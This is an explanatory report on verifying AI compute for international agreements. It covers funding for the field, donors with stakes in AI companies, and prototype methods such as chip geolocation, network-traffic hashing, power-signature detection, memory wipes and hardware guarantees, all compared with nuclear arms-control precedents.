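The call has closed, but Longview appears not to have published a list of what it funded. Its logo is on the publicity for a 2026 verification workshop, and it had offered to fund workshops, so it probably supported that one. It may not have found founders for the new research organisation, since IFP wrote in 2026 that no organisation was responsible for making sure verification technology would be ready when governments needed it.

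Longview is also not fully independent of Coefficient. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave Longview almost $16 million in general support in October 2024, and has given it other grants. If both decided against funding work on AI hardware, the field would lose most of its likely donors at once. Nuclear security was in a similar position when it depended on MacArthur.

### From 40 people to more than 100

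FLI also initiated a two-day workshop in Berkeley that brought together about 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and nonprofits who had been working separately. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that they mostly agreed on what a first working system should look like, and that many wanted to build small demonstrations from parts already on the market. They disagreed on whether a proven system would change political leaders' minds.

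Cankaya, who attended the workshop, described the field as "still tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding". Cankaya was appealing for recruits and donors in the post, and so naturally stressed the shortages, but IFP's count of 50 people is consistent with that description. The participants also found almost nobody in mainland China working on how to verify an AI treaty. This is a problem for diplomats and also for donors, who have few experts there to fund.

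On 17 May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on the Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD). Two American nonprofits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, organised it alongside a major academic conference on computer security. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) lists speakers from MIT, Harvard, the research institute RAND and Flashbots, a company that works on cryptocurrency systems. Many attendees came from neighbouring subjects such as cryptography, and could take part without making a career of AI verification. That is probably why attendance was twice IFP's count for the whole field.

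Several recipients of the 2024 grants had stayed in the field. TamperSec sent two people to Berkeley, Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic presented at AViD on ways to detect tampering, and Amodo was hiring engineers. RAND and the company Lucid Computing were also hiring.

To turn interest into work, the AViD organisers offered quick research grants, with applications due in three weeks. They also advertised Coefficient's incubator and a week-long event in Cambridge, England, where engineers could pitch ideas to funders. IFP offered $10,000 for each winning proposal, along with help finding money and a team to carry it out. These are cheap ways to find out who is interested, but they do not offer careers, whereas MacArthur tried to create careers for nuclear specialists by paying for tenured posts. Engineers may mind the lack of a career path less than physicists did, since they can usually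 go back to industry.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of the AI companies gave verification much more publicity on 28 July 2026, when they published the statement "Pacing the Frontier" shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

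The signatories worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would require, but did not ask any company to slow down. No company can easily slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later but did not want a pause now.

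The statement was useful to people who build verification devices. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) argued that the right technology would let the US and China slow AI development without having to trust each other, and cited the success of verification in nuclear arms control. Amodo may be right, but the company also hopes to supply the technology. A few weeks later, Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) introduced TIME readers to the small group of engineers working on the technology.

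### The proposed consortium

IFP turned the general request into a plan for an AI Verification Consortium, which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would lead with industry. The consortium would decide what needed checking and by when, make grants, run competitions and build a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. IFP also wanted the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, to start a verification programme like Project Vela, which funded much of the research on detecting nuclear tests.

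IFP's best argument for involving companies and government is that hardware is expensive. An up-to-date AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. One rack would have used up nearly three-quarters of the 2024 FlexHEG round. IFP thinks an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, more than donors have publicly committed to the whole field. It suggests that AI companies and the owners of large data centres contribute the equipment.

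The companies would then help set the goals and supply the machines for a technology that could later restrict them. They might steer the consortium towards checks they could easily pass. IFP's partial answer is a competition in which teams make mock agreements about their use of chips. A team could win a prize by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. Participants would therefore have a reason to expose a weak check even if the companies were happy with it.

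IFP considered having donors set up the consortium by themselves, but preferred to include the government because rival companies might not cooperate otherwise, and because diplomats know better than engineers what a treaty would need to verify. It also thought official participation would give others more confidence in the technology. The NRDC scientists who put seismometers in Kazakhstan had to work without such help, but their instruments cost far less than a modern AI cluster.

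Neither the government nor the companies appear to have publicly committed money to the consortium. IFP separately recommended that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year, but this would pay for much besides verification.

Companies have found large sums for other AI projects. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported in October that Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others were contributing to a government-led effort to use AI in science. The $2.4 billion is nearly 600 times the FlexHEG round, although much of it consists of the companies' own products, which cost them less than the stated price. In September, Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture planned to put $2 billion into evaluating AI models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). Model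 evaluation tests what an AI system can do, but it would not reveal an undeclared data centre or show that a company was training a model it had promised not to train.

Anthropic has promised something closer to compute verification. It intends to build a prototype that would mark a model's output to prove which version of the model produced it. This would help a customer or auditor confirm that a company was running the version it had submitted for testing. Amodei has also asked AI companies to accept outside evaluators inside their offices (McKay, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*). Starting with inspectors is reasonable because a company can admit them much sooner than anyone can put new devices in its data centres. But Chinese and American companies are unlikely to give each other's inspectors that access, and the devices are meant mainly for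 such cases.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

Some of the people who pay for outside scrutiny of AI have also invested in the companies that need it. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026). FLI's largest gift, by contrast, came from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

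The harshest criticism has come from Bass (2026) on social media. Bass claims that Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, held Anthropic stock worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that this was most of its portfolio. Bass says that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigated the Hugging Face break-in, depends on the same network of funders, and concludes that it is in effect on Anthropic's payroll and cannot judge the company fairly.

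That conclusion goes too far even if the figures are right. A shareholder who gives money away is separate from the company and cannot order a grantee to approve a model. But people at METR or Redwood can see that a collapse in Anthropic's share price might shrink their next grant, and this could affect which questions they ask even if nobody instructs them.

Verification complicates the charge, because it could cost AI investors money. If governments could check what data centres were doing, they could also agree to limit it, and Tallinn's $2.7 million went to companies trying to make this possible. But some kinds of verification would suit American AI companies well. Longview's call prominently featured devices that report a chip's location, which would help the United States keep advanced chips out of China. A limit on new training could also protect the companies already in the lead.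 Donors with AI shares may be sincere and still prefer such projects to ones that would hurt the leading companies.

When Smith raised the impression that Coefficient was "the Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied that it was "definitely not". He said Coefficient did not have the same personal stake as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it shared notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which funds some of the same subjects. His reply addresses the charge of taking sides between the two companies, but not the wider worry that a funder may depend on the success of AI companies in general.

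Berger made a better case for philanthropy itself, saying that Redwood and similar groups would not exist without donors, that governments move slowly and have had trouble keeping staff at their own AI institutes, and that companies should not regulate themselves. Critics of donors who hold AI shares do need to say who else would pay. Compute verification lacks the kind of public following that let UCS rely on its members for funding.

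Companies can also gain influence by supplying what investigators need. OpenAI paid for the AI processing, about $400,000, that METR used in its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). METR could hardly have examined so much activity by hand. California lawmakers have passed a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028, and the state will have to decide whether a verifier that accepts such help is still independent.

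### Money that depends on share prices

The sums may soon be much larger. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10 percent a year, that would come to:

$370 billion × 0.10 = $37 billion a year

Berger rounded this to about $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. A thousandth of the unrounded figure would be $37 million a year, several times what donors have publicly set aside for compute verification so far. But he said he had no idea how much of the money would reach Coefficient, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make their own choices.

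The money would also be hard to spend well. Asterisk magazine introduced a debate between Berger and Rob Reich, a political theorist who studies philanthropy and democracy, by asking whether there were enough capable people to absorb the money (*What should we do about all this AI money?*). In a field of 50 people, a sudden $37 million a year would come to $740,000 per person. Donors could spend some of that on hardware, but they would also need to train more engineers, which takes time no matter how much share prices rise.

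The new money could also disappear. Stan (2026) warned in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (The Next Web) that independent scrutiny was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, and a donor who promises a fixed number of its shares cannot know how much money a grantee will receive.

Nuclear security faced a similar problem on a smaller scale when a fall in AOL Time Warner stock cost the Nuclear Threat Initiative millions of dollars. AI donors can avoid this by selling some of their shares while prices are high and committing the cash for several years. That would also weaken the case against them, since grantees with secure funding have less reason to care about Anthropic's share price.

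## How compute verification works and how far prototypes have got

An agreement on AI could require a company or government to prove where its chips are, whether they are training new models or only running finished ones, which models they run, and how much chip time goes to research. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until it performs well. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference.

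To enforce a pause on training, inspectors would only need to confirm that the monitored chips are running inference with permitted models and nothing else. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in developing this check first, and warns against putting nearly all the effort into it. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is probably harder, but it would let some training continue, which governments might accept more readily than a complete halt.

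In either case, inspectors have to confirm that the chips did the work their owner declared and that they did nothing else. No single method does both well, so engineers expect to combine several.

### Locating a chip

The simplest check uses the speed of light. An inspector sets up a server at a known place and sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than:

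200,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2 = 500 km

The chip is probably much closer than the distance calculated from its reply time, because cables don't run straight and the equipment takes time to respond. These delays can only make a chip look more distant than it is. If a chip replied to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it therefore could not be in mainland China. With several servers, an inspector could narrow the area further.

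The inspector has to trust the server and be confident that the secret key has never left the chip. The method is cheap for chips that already have such a key, because they need only new software. It reveals nothing about what the chip is doing, which protects the owner's confidentiality but means the inspector can't use it to check the chip's work.

### Recording the work and running it again

To check what chips are doing, an inspector can record their network traffic and later repeat some of the work. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets out a detailed design for this, written for rival governments that assume the worst of each other. It is a working draft that invites experts to find mistakes. The system would work roughly like this:

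1. The owner's AI servers connect to the outside world only through network links with taps. A tap is a device that receives a copy of everything passing through the link.
2. The tap converts each batch of traffic into a hash, a short number that works as a fingerprint. Different traffic gives a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the traffic from the hash alone.
3. The inspector receives the hashes. The owner receives the same hashes and recalculates them, to make sure the tap is not sending out anything else. The owner also keeps the original traffic and declares what it was, for example a certain model's answer to a certain request.
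4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The owner must bring the matching traffic to a group of isolated computers inside the data centre.
5. Some of these computers belong to the owner and some to the inspector. Each set checks the traffic against the hashes, runs the declared work again, and decides whether the agreement allowed it.
6. If both sets reach the same verdict, they release it. When nothing is wrong, the inspector learns only that the chosen samples passed.

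As in the Princeton warhead test, the owner is committed before finding out what the inspector will choose. Random checks can also be sparse. Suppose one record in 1,000 is false and the inspector checks 3,000 of them. The chance of missing every false one is:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The inspector would therefore catch the owner 95 percent of the time, whether the data centre had produced a million records or a billion. Detecting a much rarer violation would require many more checks, so the two governments would have to agree on how much cheating was too little to matter.

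Repeating an honest owner's calculations will not always give exactly the same results, because AI chips round their results and the rounding errors differ slightly when the same numbers are added in a different order. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) deals with this by using hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the records and then accepting recalculated numbers that are close enough. This tolerance makes the check practical but less exact. Cankaya also cites Verde, a system that controls the order of the calculations and gets identical results on several kinds of Nvidia chip.

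Neither government would have to trust a chip supplied by the other. They would share only parts simple enough to inspect under a microscope, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. In exchange, the owner would have to accept cameras, inspections and possibly guards. Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, but nobody has built the whole system to test whether this is achievable.

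### Can a tap keep up?

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar device that would hash and timestamp all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, but gives only a schematic design. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests of whether ordinary hardware can hash traffic fast enough.

The tests used a link that carries 400 gigabits a second, or about 50 gigabytes. If all of that arrived in the smallest possible packets, there would be 595 million a second. At that rate, short hashes soon produce accidental matches. With 64-bit hashes, two different packets would get the same fingerprint after about 5.4 billion packets on average:

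5.4 billion ÷ 595 million ≈ 9 seconds

With 128-bit hashes, the average wait is more than 1,000 years, so Amodo treated 128 bits as the minimum.

A server with 32 processor cores kept up with the full link when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, which Amodo considers realistic for a data centre. It fell behind when packets were 512 bytes or smaller. A specialised Nvidia network processor reached only about 162 gigabits a second. The two fastest hashing methods rely on a secret key, and the two sides would need a way to share it because the owner has to recalculate every hash in Cankaya's design. BLAKE3, which can work without a key, kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes.

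Putting a server on every link would take up a lot of space, and newer links run at up to 1,600 gigabits a second. Cankaya would limit the number of taps by leaving out the much faster connections between AI chips. The next step is probably a reprogrammable chip built for the job. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* notes that automated trading networks, including one at the German stock exchange, already use taps based on such chips, and that they can handle 800 gigabits a second or more.

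### Zero-knowledge proofs

With zero-knowledge proofs, the owner would produce a mathematical proof that a particular model, identified only by its hash, had turned the recorded input into the recorded output. The inspector could check the proof without seeing the model or the data. The owner would not have to rerun the work in front of an inspector, and the two sides would no longer need the isolated computers. They would still need trustworthy taps, because a proof covers only the work the owner presents.

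The obstacle is that producing a proof has usually taken far more computing than the work itself. Cankaya treats these proofs as an alternative to adopt if they mature.

### Measuring power

Rerunning samples of declared work does not rule out other work on the same chips. Measuring the chips' electricity use is one way to look for that other work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip at Amodo and recorded its current for 23.4 hours, while the chip at different times sat idle, ran a small language model and trained one.

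Earlier researchers had trained detectors on labelled examples of AI training. Their detectors were 97 or 98 percent accurate in ordinary conditions but did much worse when the training was disguised in some ways they hadn't seen before. Kimpson gave a detector examples only of permitted work and had it flag anything different, so nobody had to predict what forbidden work would look like.

It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a day of continuous monitoring, it also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

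There is less evidence on false alarms. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and ran the model for less than half an hour. One alarm is too few to establish a rate. If one every 8.8 hours were the true rate, a data centre with 1,000 chips and a detector on each would have about 114 false alarms an hour.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something its owner had not declared. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the detector in alarm almost continuously. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not by itself prove a violation.

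The inspector has to trust the probe and, above all, the recordings of permitted work. When those recordings left out idling, the detector sounded the alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, which any inspector would notice. Other faults made it miss training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore have to control how the recordings are made and regularly test the detector on known training. Warhead inspectors have much the same difficulty confirming that their reference warhead is real.

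The owner gives the inspector only a record of electric current, measured with a clamp-on probe and a laboratory instrument. But Kimpson tested a single chip, with a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Large-scale training uses thousands of chips. The disguises also did not adapt to the detector, as a determined government's would. Power readings may be most useful alongside other checks. In separate work, Kimpson and two colleagues found that the readings put a much tighter limit on how much computing could be hidden if the inspector can also repeat the declared work.

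### Proving that memory is empty

Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to make sure nothing undeclared remains in a machine's memory. The inspector sends the machine a short random number. The machine uses it to calculate a very long series of numbers and writes them over everything in its memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen places and allows very little time for each answer.

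A machine that has stored the numbers can look them up, but one that hasn't must recalculate them, which takes too long. Amodo assumed a time limit of one millisecond, in which its processor could do about 40,900 of the necessary calculations. It arranged the numbers so that recalculating any one would take at least 65,536 calculations. If these numbers fill the memory, it has no room for anything else.

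The protection comes at a price, because the machine has to calculate about 2,000 times as many numbers as it finally stores. Filling 130 gigabytes in the most straightforward way would take 9.1 trillion calculations, at 40.9 million a second:

(9.1 × 10¹²) ÷ (40.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 222,000 seconds, or about 62 hours

Amodo made this much faster by dividing the memory into small blocks and filling them in parallel. Scaling up from its tests, it estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, excluding the disks. Including them, it could take more than 24 hours, because disks slow down badly during long writes. If inspectors required a weekly wipe, a 43-minute wipe would take up about 0.4 percent of the tray's working hours, and a 24-hour wipe about 14 percent.

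These are still estimates. Amodo corrected its first published times because they left out part of the security requirement. It demonstrated the basic procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, where it overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached disk. On AI servers, it expects to leave less than one gigabyte untouched, because the machine needs some software to carry out the wipe. Network switches and other data centre equipment also have memory, which Amodo has not worked out how to wipe.

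The owner reveals nothing about what was in the memory. The inspector doesn't have to trust the machine, but must know how much memory it has and that it cannot get its answers from elsewhere.

### The FlexHEG processor and enclosure

All these methods monitor AI chips from outside. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would be a device, next to the chip or inside it, that applies the inspector's rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, divides the device into a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure.

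The guarantee processor would measure the AI chip's activity through its memory, instructions, network traffic or power use. It would compare this activity with the agreed rules and issue a signed certificate if the chip had followed them. For example, the guarantee processors on many chips could add up the calculations in a training run and certify that the total was below a limit, without revealing the model. In the most secure version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could also block forbidden work. The parties to an agreement could change the rules later only with the consent of enough of the approvers they had named in advance.

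The enclosure would protect both chips from tampering. A simple one would show inspectors if somebody had opened it. A stronger one would use sensors to detect tampering and permanently disable the AI chip. Either would have to let out a lot of heat, because a single Nvidia B200 chip produces up to 1,200 watts.

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEGs to be ready for large data centres by 2027. They estimated that it would take one to four years to build the processor into all the leading AI chips, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for those chips to replace older ones in the most advanced work. That adds up to between 3.7 and 7.9 years, so they looked for parts that engineers could add to existing servers, and favoured a modified network card. However, the largest data centre companies have their own custom network equipment, which would be expensive to replace.

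They did not estimate the price of a FlexHEG, but they roughly guessed that developers would tolerate cost increases of 1 to 2 percent in normal circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with high-level support. They did calculate one part of the burden, finding that encrypting all the traffic on the fast links between chips would take about 3 percent of an Nvidia H100's computing power.

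### Whether rivals can trust the same chip

Everyone who relied on a FlexHEG would have to trust its processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and scanning randomly selected chips to check that they match it. Another option is three processors from different manufacturers, with a result accepted when two agree. Petrie and Aarne concede that a hostile government could probably defeat the best enclosures now available, though it would have trouble doing so to a large share of a data centre's chips without being noticed.

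Cankaya is much more pessimistic and recommends that engineers give low priority to making complex chips that rival governments could both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a flaw so well that even an electron microscope would almost certainly miss it. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust in a warhead inspection, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

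This is a strong argument against relying on FlexHEGs for a treaty between the United States and China. It is weaker for regulation within one country, where the government and the companies may already trust the same chipmakers and a company would find it hard to hide a large effort to defeat the device. Petrie and Aarne think that even software using the security features of existing chips might be enough for domestic regulation. Cankaya's system also needs an isolated room and constant physical monitoring at every data centre, which a FlexHEG might avoid.

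### The test sites

Amodo, one of the companies funded in the 2024 FlexHEG round, is building a pilot of the recomputation method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo reports that it is combining network taps with software for checking repeated work, and that it is also developing power analysis and memory wipes.

Lucid Computing runs a test site in a research cluster, where it has fitted verification equipment to racks of Nvidia H100 servers. A government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the equipment, has technical authority over the test plan. According to Amodo, the team publishes its results, including negative ones, which a company selling such equipment might not do.

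Amodo's description of the two sites includes no results. The measurements of hashing, memory wipes and power each cover a separate component, mostly on one or two machines. A complete system could fail in ways these tests would not show, for instance if the taps missed traffic while the power detector raised constant false alarms.

In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) concluded in December that the tools were not ready to deploy. David is not an expert and relied heavily on AI agents for the research, but the component tests support that conclusion. David thinks that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and use inspectors and satellites to check that the centres stayed off. Verification equipment would let the owners turn them back on for permitted work, which would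 make a pause much less costly and perhaps easier to agree.

### Undeclared chips and ambiguous results

A tap or a power probe reveals nothing about a data centre that its owner has kept secret. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an earlier version of the paper on hashing all traffic, explicitly excludes undeclared computing. Inspectors would have to look for hidden chips in other ways, such as through sales records, satellite images, intelligence and whistleblowers. Epoch AI's work on Horinger shows that outsiders can estimate the size of a large site, but they would have more trouble with many small ones.

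Inspectors will also find mismatched hashes hard to interpret, because a mismatch might be evidence of cheating or the result of a fault, such as a cosmic ray changing a digit in a computer's memory. Governments will do little to deter cheating if they dismiss every mismatch as a fault, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every fault as cheating. Cankaya therefore wants them to test the equipment thoroughly for false alarms and to agree beforehand on a staged investigation that gets more detailed until it finds the cause. The draft leaves open how such an investigation would work.

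### Audited reports of computing

Within one country, auditors could start work before any of the new devices are ready. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their computing power and let outside auditors check the reports. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to slow AI development.

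Lifland argues that nearly every plan for a slowdown, other than turning the chips off, needs such reports. For example, an agreement to delay large training runs would fail if a company could train on computers that the auditors were not watching. Delaying only the training runs would also let companies keep improving their methods, and AI might advance suddenly when training resumed. Lifland has only medium confidence in these arguments.

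A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explained how the reports could work. A company would record every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it took, and which data or model it used. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs by purpose, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an auditor to verify. The example below shows a company that has not slowed down:

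| Use of computing | Share |
|---|---|
| Research that makes AI more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Serving customers, where the company also trains on the results | 2% |

Capability research and the customer work used in training add up to 66 percent. In a second example, where the company has slowed down, this share falls to 20 percent and customers receive 51 percent.

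The hardest part may be deciding what counts as research that makes AI more capable. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition. They would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Companies would have to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the "other research" category, so that outsiders could judge whether the projects belonged there. Dean and Larsen also want companies to be legally liable for false reports, for instance by having them include the figures in their financial disclosures.

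The public would see only totals and short descriptions, but the company would have to trust the auditor with detailed records of its work. American companies might give an American auditor that access, but a Chinese company would be unlikely to. The costs would be mostly record-keeping and auditors' time, with no need for new chips.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version is reliable enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even when companies had strong reasons to cheat. They reached this figure by reasoning about possible attacks, and no auditor has yet tested it on a real company.

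If the 6 percent refers to all of a company's computing, it would be about 72,000 H100-equivalents in a data centre the size of Colossus 2, nearly as much as Epoch's estimate for the whole Horinger site. An error of 6 percentage points would not hide the difference between 66 percent and 20 percent. But Lifland mentions a possible limit of 10 percent on AI research, and a company that appeared to be keeping to that limit might be using 16 percent.

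## Where the nuclear precedent fits AI and where it does not

Engineers who design checks on AI chips often cite nuclear arms control as a precedent, partly because there are few others. Governments have concluded more than a dozen nuclear agreements that require verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) identifies only two other major arms control agreements since the Second World War that require it: a ban on chemical weapons and an abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

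### Baker's qualified optimism

Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement: promises by countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) weapons, and bans on testing. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure, though weaker systems have failed. Until the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked sites that governments had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb in secret, using buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Governments then gave the agency more power to look for undeclared sites.

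Baker applied this history to rules on AI training runs that need very large numbers of specialised chips. For each objection governments had raised to nuclear inspections, Baker asked whether AI inspections would provoke a stronger one. Countries may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all of them tell the IAEA where their nuclear power plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost no more than governments already accept for nuclear sites. Governments might also resist AI inspections because they have no precedent, but nuclear inspections once had none either, and the IAEA began with research reactors and took decades to reach everything else.

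Baker concluded that the problems would be about as hard as ones governments had already managed, provided that engineers developed affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and governments set up a limited inspection system early, with enough legal flexibility to expand it quickly. Amodo and others have started on the engineering, but no two governments appear to have started on the inspection system.

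The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of an AI agreement, because different nuclear systems overcame different objections over half a century, while an AI agreement might face all of them at once. The nuclear systems' clean records also reflect how seldom anyone has tested them. Baker acknowledges that the IAEA's stronger powers are nearly untested, since Iran is the only country known to have pursued a bomb while subject to them. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, one of the companies that inspectors would visit, although a company hoping to avoid inspection would have had little reason to want this conclusion.

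### Plutonium and chips

Controlling fissile material works because the material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. Advanced AI chips are a similar bottleneck. Few companies can make them, a large training run needs thousands of them, and they are housed in large data centers that use a lot of electricity.

Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian uses. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, argues that this makes AI harder to inspect, because the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use while the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. The contrast is fair for sarin but weaker for uranium, since the centrifuges that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. The article came out of a research event at the Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden.

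A bigger difference is in the evidence that cheating leaves. To make a bomb from plutonium under IAEA inspection, a country has to divert the plutonium. The agency treats 8 kilograms as enough for one weapon, and for the most sensitive materials it aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion. Secret work with uranium leaves particles, which inspectors found in samples from three suspected sites in Iran. An owner can use a chip for forbidden work without removing it from its rack, then clear its memory so that it looks like any other chip. Inspectors therefore have to monitor chips while they run, or obtain records that the owner cannot change.

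Missiles were easier to check than AI models because inspectors could measure them. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 had an identical first stage, but the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned only the SS-20. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts the measurements used to tell such missiles apart with the difficulty of confirming how a military AI model will behave. Compute verification avoids that difficulty by checking what the chips did, but it leaves the model's behaviour unchecked.

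Nuclear limits age better too. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, but developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. Suppose the amount they needed fell by half every year. After three years they would need only an eighth as much:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

A developer could then stay far below the agreed limit and still produce the kind of model the negotiators wanted to prevent. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control research implies for AI, that some models gain new abilities by using more computing when they answer questions, without a new training run.

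Inspectors would also have less time to react to AI violations. The IAEA schedules routine inspections every one, three or twelve months, depending on how long a country would need to turn the nuclear material into a weapon. A developer can copy a finished AI model and hide the copies, so Daley argues that discovering a forbidden training run after it has ended provides information but no warning.

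Seismology gave scientists outside government their best opportunity to contribute to verification, and it has no good equivalent for AI. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries. An international network of about 300 stations, which also records sound waves and samples the air, detected all six of North Korea's known tests. A training run sends out no comparable signal. Satellites can show that a data centre is busy, but not what it is computing.

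The nuclear record is a better guide to hidden data centres, though a discouraging one. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear sites that the IAEA did not detect under its older inspection rules. Even now, the agency finds suspect sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies. AI inspectors would probably depend on the same agencies.

### Secrets that belong to companies

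The governments that signed the nuclear treaties also held the main nuclear secrets. Governments would sign an AI agreement too, but companies hold most of the AI secrets.

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size. Arms control research suggests three warnings about such an agreement. The first is that evidence of compliance often reveals secrets too. Missile silos are easy to monitor because they stay in one place and have one purpose, whereas a fermenter might produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster of AI chips falls between the two. An inspector who checked it could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work.

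Daley also warns that better AI will improve spying as well as monitoring. Someone who combined a company's compliance certificates with satellite images, hiring records and power use might learn when it ran its experiments, even if each certificate confirmed only that the company had kept the rules. The company also has to consider what a future AI system might learn from stored data. After the *Slava* experiment, weapons designers at Livermore similarly worked out more about the Soviet warhead than the outside scientists had thought possible.

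The third warning is that politicians decide how much verification is enough. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a seismologist, but the disagreement helped keep underground tests out of that year's treaty.

Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. A country that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. The other side becomes less certain that the country is complying, and opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. AI speeds this up by improving both spying and evasion. Daley proposes to slow it by testing exactly what each device reveals and giving the inspected country a record of how inspectors used its data.

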